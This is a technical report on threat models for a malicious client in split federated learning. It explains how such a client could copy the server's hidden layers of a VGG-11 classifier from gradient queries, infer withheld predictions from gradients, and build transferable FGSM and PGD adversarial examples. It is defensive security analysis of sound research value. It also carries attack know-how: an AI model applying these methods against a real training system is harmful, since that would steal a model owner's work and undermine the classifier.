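# Threat models for a malicious client in collaborative learning: what the client can see, what it can copy, and when its attacks transfer

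## How collaborative training divides a model between clients and a server

Collaborative machine learning lets several parties train one model while each keeps its own data. The usual examples are hospitals, banks and phone owners, who cannot or will not pool their records, although a model trained on all the records would probably do better than one trained on any single collection. A server coordinates the work, and the parties, called clients, carry out part of the computation. In federated learning, every client receives the whole model. In split federated learning, a client runs only the first layers of a neural network, and the server keeps the remaining layers to itself.

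Withholding those layers makes the model harder to steal, but perhaps not hard enough. A malicious client outwardly follows the protocol but aims to copy or attack the model. It could train a substitute for the missing layers, join it to the layers it already has, and use the result to design inputs that the real model gets wrong. Whether this works depends on the threat model, which is a description of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Writing one requires knowing exactly what the client and server send each other during training.

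### Layers, loss and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's output with its own stored numbers, called parameters or weights, and passes the result on. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns these class scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

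Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the true label. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises or falls when that parameter changes a little. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus. Each layer combines its own values from the forward pass with the gradient at its output and needs nothing else from the layers above it, so two computers can split one network between them. Backpropagation can also compute the gradient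 with respect to values that are not parameters, such as an intermediate output or the input image.

### An eleven-layer example

The standard test case here is VGG-11, an image classifier introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014). It has eight convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) reports 91.89 per cent validation accuracy for VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes.

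In this report, L is the number of layers in the whole network and N is the number on the server, so the client holds L minus N. In the running example, L is 11 and N is 5. The client has the first six convolutional layers, and the server has the last two convolutional layers and all three fully connected ones. *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the same six-and-five division but uses N for the whole network and L for the client's part.

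The number of layers on each side of the cut is a poor measure of how much of the model the server has kept back, because layers differ greatly in size. In the original eleven-layer network, which Simonyan and Zisserman built for larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the six layers before the cut contain about 4.5 million of the 133 million parameters, some 3 per cent. The first fully connected layer alone has more than 100 million. That layer shrinks with the smaller CIFAR-10 images, so the client's share rises.

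### Federated learning gives every client the whole model

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning with phones as the intended clients. In each round, the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the global model's current parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data for a few passes and returns the new parameters. The server then averages the returned parameters, giving more weight to clients with more examples.

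Federated averaging combines the clients' models by averaging their corresponding parameters, and it restarts all the clients from a shared model in every round. McMahan and colleagues showed why the shared start helps. When they averaged two digit classifiers trained from different random starting points, the result was bad, but when both had started from the same point, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. Split federated learning later adopted this averaging step for the client's layers.

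The drawback for the model's owner is that every selected client receives the whole network, because a client cannot train a network it does not have. Li and colleagues point out that a free-rider can join, download the latest version and leave with the finished model. Such an attacker does not need to extract the model or build a surrogate.

### Split learning keeps some layers on the server

In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, Gupta and Raskar (2018) cut the network in two. The client computes the first layers and sends their output to the server, which computes the rest and returns a gradient. They argue that with a single client, this gives the same result as training on one machine. Applying the first layers and then the rest computes the same function as the whole network, and the chain rule lets backpropagation stop at the cut and resume on the other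 side.

In Gupta and Raskar's scheme, multiple clients take turns training. Each client fetches the client-side parameters from the client that trained last, then trains on its own data. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) adapted the scheme to medical institutions, including a version in which they do not share their labels.

Taking turns is slow because all the other clients sit idle. Split federated learning, described in *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020), lets clients work in parallel and keeps their layers in step by averaging them, as federated learning does. The method is no longer exactly equivalent to ordinary training, and the measured loss of accuracy varied. On photographs of skin lesions, an 18-layer network reached 79.0 and 79.2 per cent in the two variants tested, against 77.5 per cent for federated learning and 79.3 per cent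 for training in one place. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller network reached 62.6 and 63.8 per cent, against 69.4 per cent for federated learning and 72.1 per cent for training in one place. A 16-layer relative of VGG-11 failed to converge on CIFAR-10 in either variant, which Thapa and colleagues attributed to untuned settings or similar factors. Li and colleagues later reported 91.89 per cent for VGG-11, which suggests that splitting itself did not cause the failure.

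The design is still current. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) credits SplitFed with removing the bottleneck of clients taking turns. It also describes where to cut the model as a highly sensitive choice in split training, because the cut's position shifts the balance between performance and privacy.

### One step of split federated training

In the version that Li and colleagues use, one step with VGG-11 runs as follows.

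1. The client takes a batch of images x with labels y, and runs the images through its six layers. The output is the activation, A = C(x), where C stands for the client-side layers. The client sends A and y to the server.
2. The server runs A through its five layers, obtains class scores, and computes the cross-entropy loss ℒ against y.
3. The server backpropagates from the loss down to the cut. This gives it the gradients for its own parameters, with which it updates its five layers, and also ∇ₐℒ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation.
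4. The server sends ∇ₐℒ to the client.
5. The client continues the backpropagation through its six layers and updates them.

Papers in this field often call the activation "smashed data" and the point where the model is split the "cut layer", as *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023) does. If the CIFAR-10 version keeps the original pooling steps, which shrink the image between layers, the sixth layer turns one photograph into 512 grids of 4 by 4 numbers, or 8,192 numbers in total. The gradient that comes back has the same shape.

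After a full pass through the data, called an epoch, the clients' six-layer parts differ because each client trained on different images. A server averages these parts and sends the result to every client. Thapa and colleagues use a second machine, the "fed server", for the averaging, so that the main server never handles the client-side parameters. Li and colleagues use the main server for the averaging too.

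The two variants of Thapa and colleagues differ on the server's side. In the first, the server runs a separate copy of its layers for each client in parallel and averages the copies. In the second, it keeps a single copy and updates it after each client's batch, in random order. Li and colleagues used the second variant in 2023 and the first in *EMGAN*, so the two papers' results come from slightly different training procedures.

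### What crosses the network

| Direction | What | When |
|---|---|---|
| Client to server | The activation for each image in the batch | Every step |
| Client to server | The label of each image | Every step |
| Client to server | The client's updated copy of the client-side layers | At each averaging |
| Server to client | The gradient of the loss with respect to the activation | Every step |
| Server to client | The averaged client-side layers | At each averaging |

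The images never have to leave the client, but the server may be able to reconstruct them from the activations, which limits how early in the network the cut can come. The server never has to send out its parameters, the loss value, the class scores or the predicted label.

Predictions and gradients matter most. Earlier methods of copying a model through its public interface submit inputs and train on the answers, so they need predictions. In split federated training, a client can update its layers without seeing predictions, as Li and colleagues note in *EMGAN*, so the server can block those methods by withholding predictions without harming training. It cannot also withhold gradients, because the clients' layers would stop improving. These gradients still carry information about the predictions, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities that the server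 computed.

The list also applies only to training. A client that wants to use the finished model has only six of the eleven layers, so it must ask the server to compute the rest, and the server would naturally return a prediction. Anyone whose security claim depends on the client not having access to predictions should therefore specify whether the claim covers deployment. They should also specify the layout, because in U-shaped split learning the client holds the last layers as well as the first and computes the predictions itself (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*).

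Thapa and colleagues argued from the design that clients cannot infer the server's parameters, because they see only the gradients at the cut. They did not test this with an attack.

### Decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so one can treat it as a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. An input that crosses it gets a different label.

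An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why small alterations can be enough. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average size of m. If an attacker raises each input by a small amount ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where the weight is negative, the sum grows by ε × m × n, although no input moves by more than ε. With 3,072 inputs and an ε of 0.01, the sum grows by about 31m. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel. For a whole network, the gradient with respect to the input shows the attacker which way to shift each input.

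The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) follows directly from this. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℒ(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its true label, and sign(·) keeps only the plus or minus of each slope. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. With an ε of 0.1 on preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a convolutional network to 87.15 per cent.

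One step relies on the slope at the starting point, which may no longer be right a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵢ₊₁ = clip(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓℒ(xᵢ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and "clip" keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) describes PGD as a multi-step variant of FGSM. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes a closely related iterative method and reports that it gave better results than a single step.

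Both formulas above describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong label, t, in advance. The formulas then use t in place of y and a minus sign in place of the plus, so that each step lowers the loss for t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states the goal as finding the point within distance ε of the original that has the smallest loss for t. This is harder than an untargeted attack because the input has to end up in one particular region, not just leave its own.

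FGSM and PGD both use ∇ₓℒ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and computing it requires every layer of the network. During training, a client can get this gradient with almost no extra computation. In the fifth step above, it carries the server's gradient back through its own six layers to get the gradient for the image. But this gradient applies only to the model as it was at that moment. A fifty-step PGD example would take fifty exchanges with the server, which may update its layers between them, and the exchanges stop when training ends. To attack the finished model, the client has to compute gradients alone, so it needs a surrogate for the server's five layers.

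## Writing down what the malicious client knows, can do and wants

The quality of the surrogate a client can build depends on what the client starts with and what the server returns to it. In the threat model Li and colleagues described in 2023, the client has white-box access to its own layers and grey-box access to the server's. It can make gradient queries, sending an activation and a label and receiving the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, but it cannot make prediction queries, which would let it submit an input and receive the model's label or class scores.

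This leaves several questions open, such as how many queries the client gets, what data it has, and whether the model is still changing when the attack begins. A usable threat model answers each question and states whether the answer follows from the training protocol or is an assumption. The model's owner can often make an assumption false, for example by keeping the architecture secret, but cannot withhold what the client needs for training.

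### "Grey-box" has no fixed meaning

White-box access means knowing a model's architecture and parameters. Black-box access means knowing nothing about the model's internals and, at most, being able to submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access lies between the two, and authors disagree about where.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and also for one who has similar training data but not the weights. These two attackers may have no knowledge in common. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses the term for attacks that transfer from one model to another, even when the architectures differ significantly. Its definition of white-box access also includes the training and test data. By that definition, a malicious client lacks white-box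 access even to its own six layers, because it has never seen the other clients' images.

More formal notation helps only a little. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) uses a scheme from earlier work that writes the attacker's knowledge as (D, X, f, w), for training data, input features, learning algorithm and trained parameters. A hat over a letter marks partial knowledge, and the grey-box attacker has a hat on all four. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, the "limited-knowledge" attacker fully knows the features and learning algorithm and has to estimate only the rest. Even if two papers put hats on the same letters, D̂ could stand for fifty photographs in one and five thousand in the other.

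Li and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean that the client knows the architecture and loss function of the server's layers but not their parameters. The term has the same meaning here, but it covers only three of the items a specification needs.

### Architecture, parameters and loss

A client must know the architecture of its own layers because it runs them. During training, it also learns the shape of the activation that the server's layers accept and the set of labels they distinguish, but the server never sends it the number, type or width of those layers.

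Li and colleagues assume that the client knows these details anyway. This is often realistic, since anyone who recognises the first six layers of VGG-11 can look up the other five, and hospitals training a model together would probably agree on its design beforehand. The assumption is also cautious, because a defence that works against a well-informed client should work against one that has to guess. It matters little in the running example, where most of the attacks still worked when Li and colleagues gave the surrogate a slightly wrong architecture.

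The client also needs the parameters of its own layers, because it runs and updates them at every training step. The protocol therefore gives every client, honest or malicious, white-box access to the client-side layers.

The 2023 version of the algorithm averages the clients' copies of the six layers at the start of each epoch. A client that leaves after the last training step therefore has its own latest copy, not the final average, unless the server sends out that average for deployment. The specification should state which copy the attacker has.

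A client has white-box access unless its owner cannot look inside the software. For example, a company could distribute an app that stores the client-side layers in encrypted form, runs them internally and sends the activations over an encrypted connection, so that the phone's owner takes part in training without seeing the parameters. Keeping the parameters hidden requires hardware that isolates the computation, or methods that compute on encrypted numbers. Encrypting the stored file alone is not enough, because ordinary software has to decrypt the parameters to use them, and someone who controls the device can read its memory.

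Khan and Michalas (2025) describe one scheme of the second kind in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on split learning. The scheme protects both data and model parameters in split federated learning by using functional encryption, which allows a chosen computation on encrypted data and limits what else the result reveals. They note that its reliance on integers reduces accuracy and that few implementations exist. Anyone relying on such a scheme should check whom it protects the parameters from, because it can hide a client's layers from the server without hiding them from the client.

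Sealing the layers would weaken the attacker considerably. With 1,000 training images and the client's six layers, Li and colleagues' best surrogate reached 90.82 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.64 per cent when they trained the whole network from scratch on the same number of images. A sealed app might also stop its owner from choosing which activations and labels to send, which would prevent most of the gradient attacks.

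Any claim that the client knows the loss function is an assumption, because the server computes the loss and does not have to tell clients the formula. Cross-entropy is an easy guess for a classifier, but an owner could add terms or soften the labels. A wrong guess matters most to an attacker who trains the surrogate until its gradients match the server's, because the gradients are comparable only if they come from the same loss.

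### Gradient queries and prediction queries

The server has to answer gradient queries, but honest training needs only a narrow kind. An honest client sends the activations of real images with their true labels, usually once per epoch. Some attackers in the 2023 experiments instead started from random noise and adjusted it over 20 or 50 queries until the loss was small. Others sent one image with each of the ten labels in turn.

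The protocol does not require the server to answer all of these queries. The server cannot see the images, but it can see the activations and could notice the same one arriving with ten different labels. It could also ration its replies, as Li and colleagues propose in *EMGAN*. A specification that lists "gradient queries allowed" should therefore distinguish honest queries, which the server is known to answer, from all others, which it is only assumed to answer.

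Li and colleagues assume that the server refuses prediction queries, which training does not need. They have good reason, since older extraction methods worked very well against the split model when they allowed predictions. If a server does return predictions, for instance after deployment, the specification should say how much each answer contains. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five levels of detail:

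- the top label alone
- the top label with its confidence score
- the labels and scores of the k most likely classes
- the scores of all classes
- the logits, which are the raw class scores before softmax

A client that is refused predictions may still be able to work them out from the gradients it receives. Suppose a model with two classes gives an image the probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the client sends the image's activation twice, once with each label. With softmax and cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the class scores is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted from the submitted label's entry, which is (−p₂, p₂) for the first label and (p₁, −p₁) for the second. Backpropagation to the cut applies the same linear map to both, so the client receives two gradients that point in opposite directions, with lengths in the ratio p₂ to p₁. If the first is a quarter as long as the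 second, the model gave class 1 a probability of 0.8.

With ten classes, the same algebra gives

p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + p₁₀g₁₀ = 0

where gₖ is the gradient that the server returns for label k. The client has all ten gradients and knows that the probabilities add up to one, so it can usually solve for them. Ten gradient queries would then buy one full prediction. For this to work, all ten gradients have to come from the same state of the server's layers, so the client would put them in one batch. Rounding would blur the answer, and so would techniques that make the server's layers behave randomly or mix information between the images in a batch.

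Li and colleagues collected gradients for all ten labels, but they used the similarities between those gradients to approximate the class probabilities instead of solving for them exactly. Anyone who claims that clients get no predictions should also say whether a client may submit one activation with several labels.

### Data and labels

Nothing in the protocol gives one client another client's images. What the attacker has to work with is an assumption, and Li and colleagues distinguish three cases:

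- **Noise.** The attacker has no useful images and generates random inputs. This fits a free-rider, or a client whose own images are too different to help.
- **A similar dataset.** The attacker has natural images with different labels from the victim's. Their example is CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, used against a model trained on CIFAR-10.
- **Some of the real training data.** The attacker has a small subset of the images that the victim model learns from.

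The third case describes an ordinary participant, since a client normally brings data of its own. But the amount of data counted as "small" has varied widely. Li and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in one 2023 setting and 5,000 in another. Their *EMGAN* paper set the limit at under 2 per cent and used 50 images for the main result. Because the largest of these amounts is a hundred times the smallest, the specification needs to state how many images the client has. It also needs to list the classes they cover, because a client may see only some classes, and the attack weakened sharply when the attacker had images from only two of the ten.

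Data and queries can partly replace each other, as Jagielski and colleagues showed in an experiment on ordinary black-box extraction. Their attacker had the CIFAR-10 training images without labels and used one prediction query to get each label. With 250 queries, a copy trained only on the labelled images reached 53.35 per cent accuracy. Also learning from the unlabelled images raised this to 87.98 per cent, more than the first method achieved with 4,000 queries. A query limit therefore means little unless the threat model also specifies what data the attacker holds.

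The specification should also cover the data the attacker uses to check its progress. In 2023, Li and colleagues tried several settings for each attack and reported the best accuracy and fidelity. A real attacker with no validation images could not tell which version was best, so in *EMGAN* Li and colleagues reported the surrogate's final accuracy. The earlier figures are better read as what a well-tuned attack could reach.

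The client supplies the labels, and the server has no images to check them against, so an attacker can attach any label to any activation. The noise-based attacks depend on this. If the server or another party holds the labels, the attacker can't choose them, and the specification has to change.

### Number of attackers, starting time and query budget

The number of malicious clients is an assumption. Several clients working together could pool their images and queries, and would make up a larger share of the training. Li and colleagues found that with more malicious clients, the server's gradients became more consistent from one query to the next, which helps the attackers.

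The total number of clients also matters, and papers differ on whether it includes the attacker. The 2023 experiments without training data added one attacker to five or ten honest clients, so a "ten-client" test had eleven participants. In *EMGAN*, the attacker is one of the five clients. The attacker also affects the model it wants to copy, since its queries are training steps. In the 2023 tests, noise and false labels lowered the victim model's accuracy by 2 to 3 per cent, a drop that a server that monitors accuracy might detect.

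The protocol does not determine when an attack starts either. In the 2023 tests of training from scratch, which ran for 200 epochs, the gradient attacks began at epoch 120 or 160, when the model was close to its final accuracy and changing more slowly. In *EMGAN*, the attacker begins at the first epoch and trains its surrogate alongside the real model. This requires a client that is present throughout, so the result does not apply to one that joins for the last forty epochs. The server's layers barely change when clients fine-tune an existing model, so the specification should also include whether they are doing that or training a new one.

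Finally, the query budget limits how many gradients the attacker can collect. A natural benchmark is the number of queries an honest client makes. A client with 5,000 images makes 5,000 gradient queries per epoch, or a million over 200 epochs. An attacker that starts at epoch 160 and queries at the same rate gets about 200,000 gradients. In the fine-tuning tests, Li and colleagues tried budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries.

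The same query budget can be ample for one attack and tight for another, so it helps to state what each attack can produce with it. At 20 queries per image, 100,000 queries produce 5,000 artificial images. At ten labels per image, they produce a full set of gradients for 10,000 images.

### What counts as a successful copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for copying a model: theft, where the attacker uses the copy instead of paying for the original, and reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare another attack, such as building adversarial examples. The malicious client may have both motives, but they call for different measures of success.

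Someone who sees only a network's inputs and outputs cannot recover its exact parameters. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so no set of outputs can show which version the owner has.

The next most demanding goal is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the victim for every input. Jagielski and colleagues show that testing two networks for equivalence is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, even with both sets of weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) therefore uses a version with tolerances, in which outputs may differ by a small amount and a tiny fraction of inputs may exceed that limit. Checking is simple if that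 fraction is one in a billion but infeasible if it is zero.

Li and colleagues set functional equivalence aside as too difficult in practice. They cite earlier work showing that gradient queries alone recover the weights of a two-layer ReLU network only up to their signs, and the server in the running example has five layers. They aim for accuracy and fidelity instead. Write V(x) for the label that the victim model gives to input x, and S(x) for the label that the surrogate gives. Then

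accuracy = Pr[S(x) = y], for images x with true labels y drawn from the task's data

fidelity = Pr[S(x) = V(x)], for images x drawn from a chosen distribution

In practice, accuracy is the share of test examples the surrogate gets right, and fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the victim, including those where both give the same wrong answer.

Surrogates with the same accuracy can differ in fidelity, the rate at which they agree with the victim. Suppose that the victim is right on 92 per cent of images and the surrogate on 91 per cent. If they make their mistakes on different images, they agree on only 83 per cent. If the surrogate repeats all the victim's mistakes and adds a few of its own, they agree on 99 per cent. Both surrogates are equally useful to a thief, but someone preparing adversarial examples would prefer the second because its decision boundary is probably more similar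 to the victim's.

Fidelity is defined over a chosen distribution, and that choice also matters. Jagielski and colleagues trained ten copies of one model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using the same answers but a different random start and order of examples for each copy. The copies agreed on 93.4 per cent of ordinary test images, 67.1 per cent of adversarial examples built on the original model with FGSM, and 60.2 per cent of random inputs. High fidelity on clean images is therefore weak evidence of agreement on altered ones, and a specification for an attacker who wants adversarial examples should require fidelity on both.

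### How general frameworks compare

Listing assumptions about the attacker goes back at least to *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013. The paper describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge can include some or all of the training set, the way the system represents its inputs, the type of learning algorithm, the trained classifier, and feedback from the classifier. The paper's limited-knowledge attacker lacks the classifier and its training data, so it collects similar data, trains a surrogate on it, using the target's own labels where it can get them, and attacks the surrogate.

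This is close to what the malicious client does, but two parts of the scheme don't fit split training. Biggio and colleagues treat the trained classifier as a single item, whereas the client has six of its eleven layers. They also let the attacker alter only test inputs, not training data. The malicious client fools the model after training but gathers its information during training, through queries that change the model. Their framework does include a limit on how far the attacker may alter an input, which is ε for adversarial images.

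*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by type of learning method, life-cycle stage, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The life-cycle stage is the useful addition here, because a client that queries during training and attacks after deployment is active in two stages. In a set of slides, Vassilev divides attacker knowledge into the usual white-, grey- and black-box classes, so anyone who uses that division still has to specify what a grey-box attacker knows.

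For black-box attacks, Suya and Hong (2023), in *SoK*, propose three finer questions: how detailed the model's feedback is, whether the attacker can query it interactively, and how much extra data the attacker has and how good it is. When they sorted published attacks this way, they found stronger baselines that challenged earlier claims of state-of-the-art performance. Malicious-client attacks also risk being compared with baselines that are too weak, so anyone who presents a new gradient attack for a client with real training images should compare it with an attack that uses the images and the client's layers but no gradients. That simple method was among the most effective in 2023.

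Reviews of split learning mostly consider threats to the clients' data, so they are less help here than their titles suggest. Shabbir and colleagues sort attacks into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation, none of which covers a client copying the server's layers. They use "functionality stealing" for the reverse case, in which an attacker imitates the client's layers to recover private inputs. Khan and Michalas similarly ask whether an attacker needs the client's architecture or weights. Their table marks each assumption as required, helpful or unnecessary for the attack, and that format is worth adopting.

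### A completed specification

The table covers the running example, VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with L = 11 and N = 5. It describes the 2023 fine-tuning case for an attacker with some real training data. The last column marks the assumptions that made a difference when Li and colleagues varied them in either paper.

| Item | Specification | Basis | Did it matter in tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client-side layers | Architecture and current parameters known | Required by training | Yes, greatly |
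| Server-side architecture | Known | Assumed | Little, for most attacks |
| Server-side parameters | Unknown throughout | Server never has to send them | Yes: more hidden layers made copying harder |
| Loss function | Cross-entropy, known | Assumed | Not varied |
| Gradient queries | Any activation with any label, during training only | Honest queries required, others assumed | Yes, for attackers without real training data |
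| Prediction queries | None, during or after training | Assumed | Yes, greatly |
| Data held | 1,000 real training images from all ten classes | Assumed | Yes, greatly |
| Labels | True labels known for own images, any label may be sent | Client supplies the labels, server assumed not to check | Not varied |
| Malicious clients | One | Assumed | Yes, when training from scratch |
| Start of attack | During fine-tuning, with the server's layers almost fixed | Assumed | Yes, greatly for gradient attacks |
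| Query budget | Up to 100,000 gradient queries | Assumed | Yes, for attackers without real training data |
| Goal | High accuracy and fidelity, then adversarial examples within a stated ε | Assumed | Yes: targeted and untargeted attacks transferred at different rates |

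## Why a surrogate with a similar decision boundary lets attacks transfer

Li and colleagues treat fidelity as a step towards adversarial attacks, for which the client wants a surrogate whose decision boundary resembles the victim model's. But fidelity only measures whether two models give the same labels, while FGSM and PGD rely on gradients. For the attack to transfer, a change to the image that raises the surrogate's loss must also raise the victim's. This is likely when the models agree on labels, but a small calculation shows that it is not guaranteed.

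### The angle between two gradients

Take an image x with true label y. Write gᵥ for the gradient of the victim model's loss with respect to the image, and gₛ for the surrogate's. For a small perturbation δ, the victim's loss changes by roughly the slope times the step:

ℒᵥ(x + δ) ≈ ℒᵥ(x) + δ · gᵥ

After training the client cannot compute gᵥ, so it chooses the δ that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If it may move the image a total (Euclidean) distance of ε, that δ points along gₛ:

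δ = ε gₛ / ‖gₛ‖

Here ‖gₛ‖ is the length of gₛ. Putting this δ into the first formula gives the rise in the victim's loss:

δ · gᵥ = ε ‖gᵥ‖ cos θ ≤ ε ‖gᵥ‖

The angle between the two gradients is θ. The right-hand side is the white-box case, in which the attacker uses the victim's own gradient, so cos θ is 1. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and used it to explain why earlier researchers had found that the cosine predicts transfer well.

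Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, because its length cancels out. If the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's is 0.5, the attack has half the white-box effect. Two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so even a surrogate with a cosine of 0.2 is about ten times as useful as random noise.

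FGSM limits the change to each pixel instead of the total distance, so it uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The white-box bound becomes ε times the sum of the absolute values of the victim's slopes. If the surrogate has the right sign on pixels that make up three quarters of that sum and the wrong sign on the rest, the attack has half the white-box effect, because the wrong quarter is subtracted from the right three quarters.

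The other factor, ‖gᵥ‖, depends only on the victim. A model with large input gradients is easy to attack from any reasonably aligned surrogate, and its owner can reduce them without knowing what surrogate the attacker has. Demontis and colleagues reduced the input gradients of a small neural network by increasing its weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the network made fewer errors under attack.

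This argument assumes the loss is approximately linear near x. The approximation is good for small perturbations and smooth models, and gets worse as ε grows or the loss surface curves more sharply.

### Full fidelity without transfer

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the victim model classifies it by the sign of its score, x₁. The input (1, 0) has a score of 1, and the attacker may move it a distance of 1.2.

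One surrogate's decision boundary is tilted by 30 degrees, so it classifies inputs by the sign of 0.87x₁ + 0.5x₂. Another's is tilted by 60 degrees, so it classifies them by the sign of 0.5x₁ + 0.87x₂. In each case the attacker moves the input in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score fastest.

| Model used to build the attack | Cosine with the victim's gradient | Input after the attack | Victim's score | Victim fooled? |
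|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 1 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | Yes |
| Surrogate tilted by 30° | 0.87 | (−0.04, −0.6) | −0.04 | Yes, barely |
| Surrogate tilted by 60° | 0.5 | (0.4, −1.04) | 0.4 | No |

Both surrogates agree with the victim on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so a test set of those two points would give both a fidelity of 100 per cent, although only one of them produces an attack that works. The two points do not vary in x₂, so they cannot show how much weight a surrogate gives it. On inputs spread evenly in all directions, the first surrogate would agree with the victim 83 per cent of the time and the second 67 per cent. Real images also vary much more in some directions than in others, so a test set of clean images can fail to show how much weight a surrogate gives to the directions in which they vary little.

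The example also shows that a larger ε lets attacks transfer from a worse surrogate. The victim's boundary is 1 away in the best direction and 1/cos θ away in a direction that is off by θ, which gives 1.15 for the first surrogate and 2 for the second. With ε = 1.2, attacks transfer from any surrogate tilted by less than about 34 degrees, which includes only the first. With ε = 2.1, they transfer from both. A transfer rate reported without its ε is therefore weak evidence of how good the copy is.

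An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake will often stop too early. The 30-degree surrogate misclassifies the example at a distance of 0.87, when the victim's score is still 0.25. Demontis and colleagues therefore push every example as far as the limit allows to maximize the surrogate's confidence in the wrong class, instead of looking for the smallest change that works.

### What the client's own layers contribute

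So far the surrogate could be any model. The malicious client's surrogate is unusual because its first six layers come from the victim. As before, C stands for the client-side layers and A = C(x) for the activation. Write aᵥ and aₛ for the gradients of the victim's and the surrogate's loss with respect to A. The chain rule gives

gᵥ = Jᵀaᵥ and gₛ = Jᵀaₛ

J is the Jacobian of C at x, a table of how fast each number in the activation changes with each number in the image, and ᵀ swaps its rows and columns. Both formulas have the same J, because both models use the same six layers on the same image. Any difference between the input gradients must come from a difference at the cut:

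gᵥ − gₛ = Jᵀ(aᵥ − aₛ)

If the surrogate's five layers return the correct gradient at the cut, the client can backpropagate it through its own layers to the input, and the attack is as strong as a white-box one. For PGD, the gradient must be correct at every step, not only at the original image.

The client does not need an exact match. In the running example, Jᵀ maps 8,192 numbers at the cut to 3,072 at the image, so aₛ can be wrong in at least 5,120 independent directions without changing gₛ. But Jᵀ can also magnify a small error at the cut into a large one at the image. A surrogate that closely matches the server's gradients is therefore promising, but the client would have to map those gradients back to the image to know what its attack will do.

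Li and colleagues measured how often attacks transferred but not the angles between the gradients, so this result is derived rather than measured. The derivation also requires the deployed client-side layers to match the copy in the surrogate. If they differ, the two models have different Jacobians and activations, so even a perfect copy of the server's layers would give a slightly wrong gradient.

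There are several ways for the condition to fail:

- The client may leave with its own latest layers instead of the final average. The gap is probably small in the 2023 experiments, where the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had fallen from 0.05 to 0.0004 by the last 40 epochs.
- The owner may compress or retrain the client-side layers before deployment.
- The attacker may change them itself. Li and colleagues used the client's layers to initialise the surrogate, and if an attacker goes on training those layers along with the rest, the copy drifts away from the original.

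### Gradient queries end with training

During training, the client can get gᵥ from the server's replies, so it needs no surrogate. During fine-tuning, when the server's layers hardly change, it could run PGD directly on the victim model. At fifty steps per image, 100,000 gradient queries would be enough for 2,000 adversarial examples.

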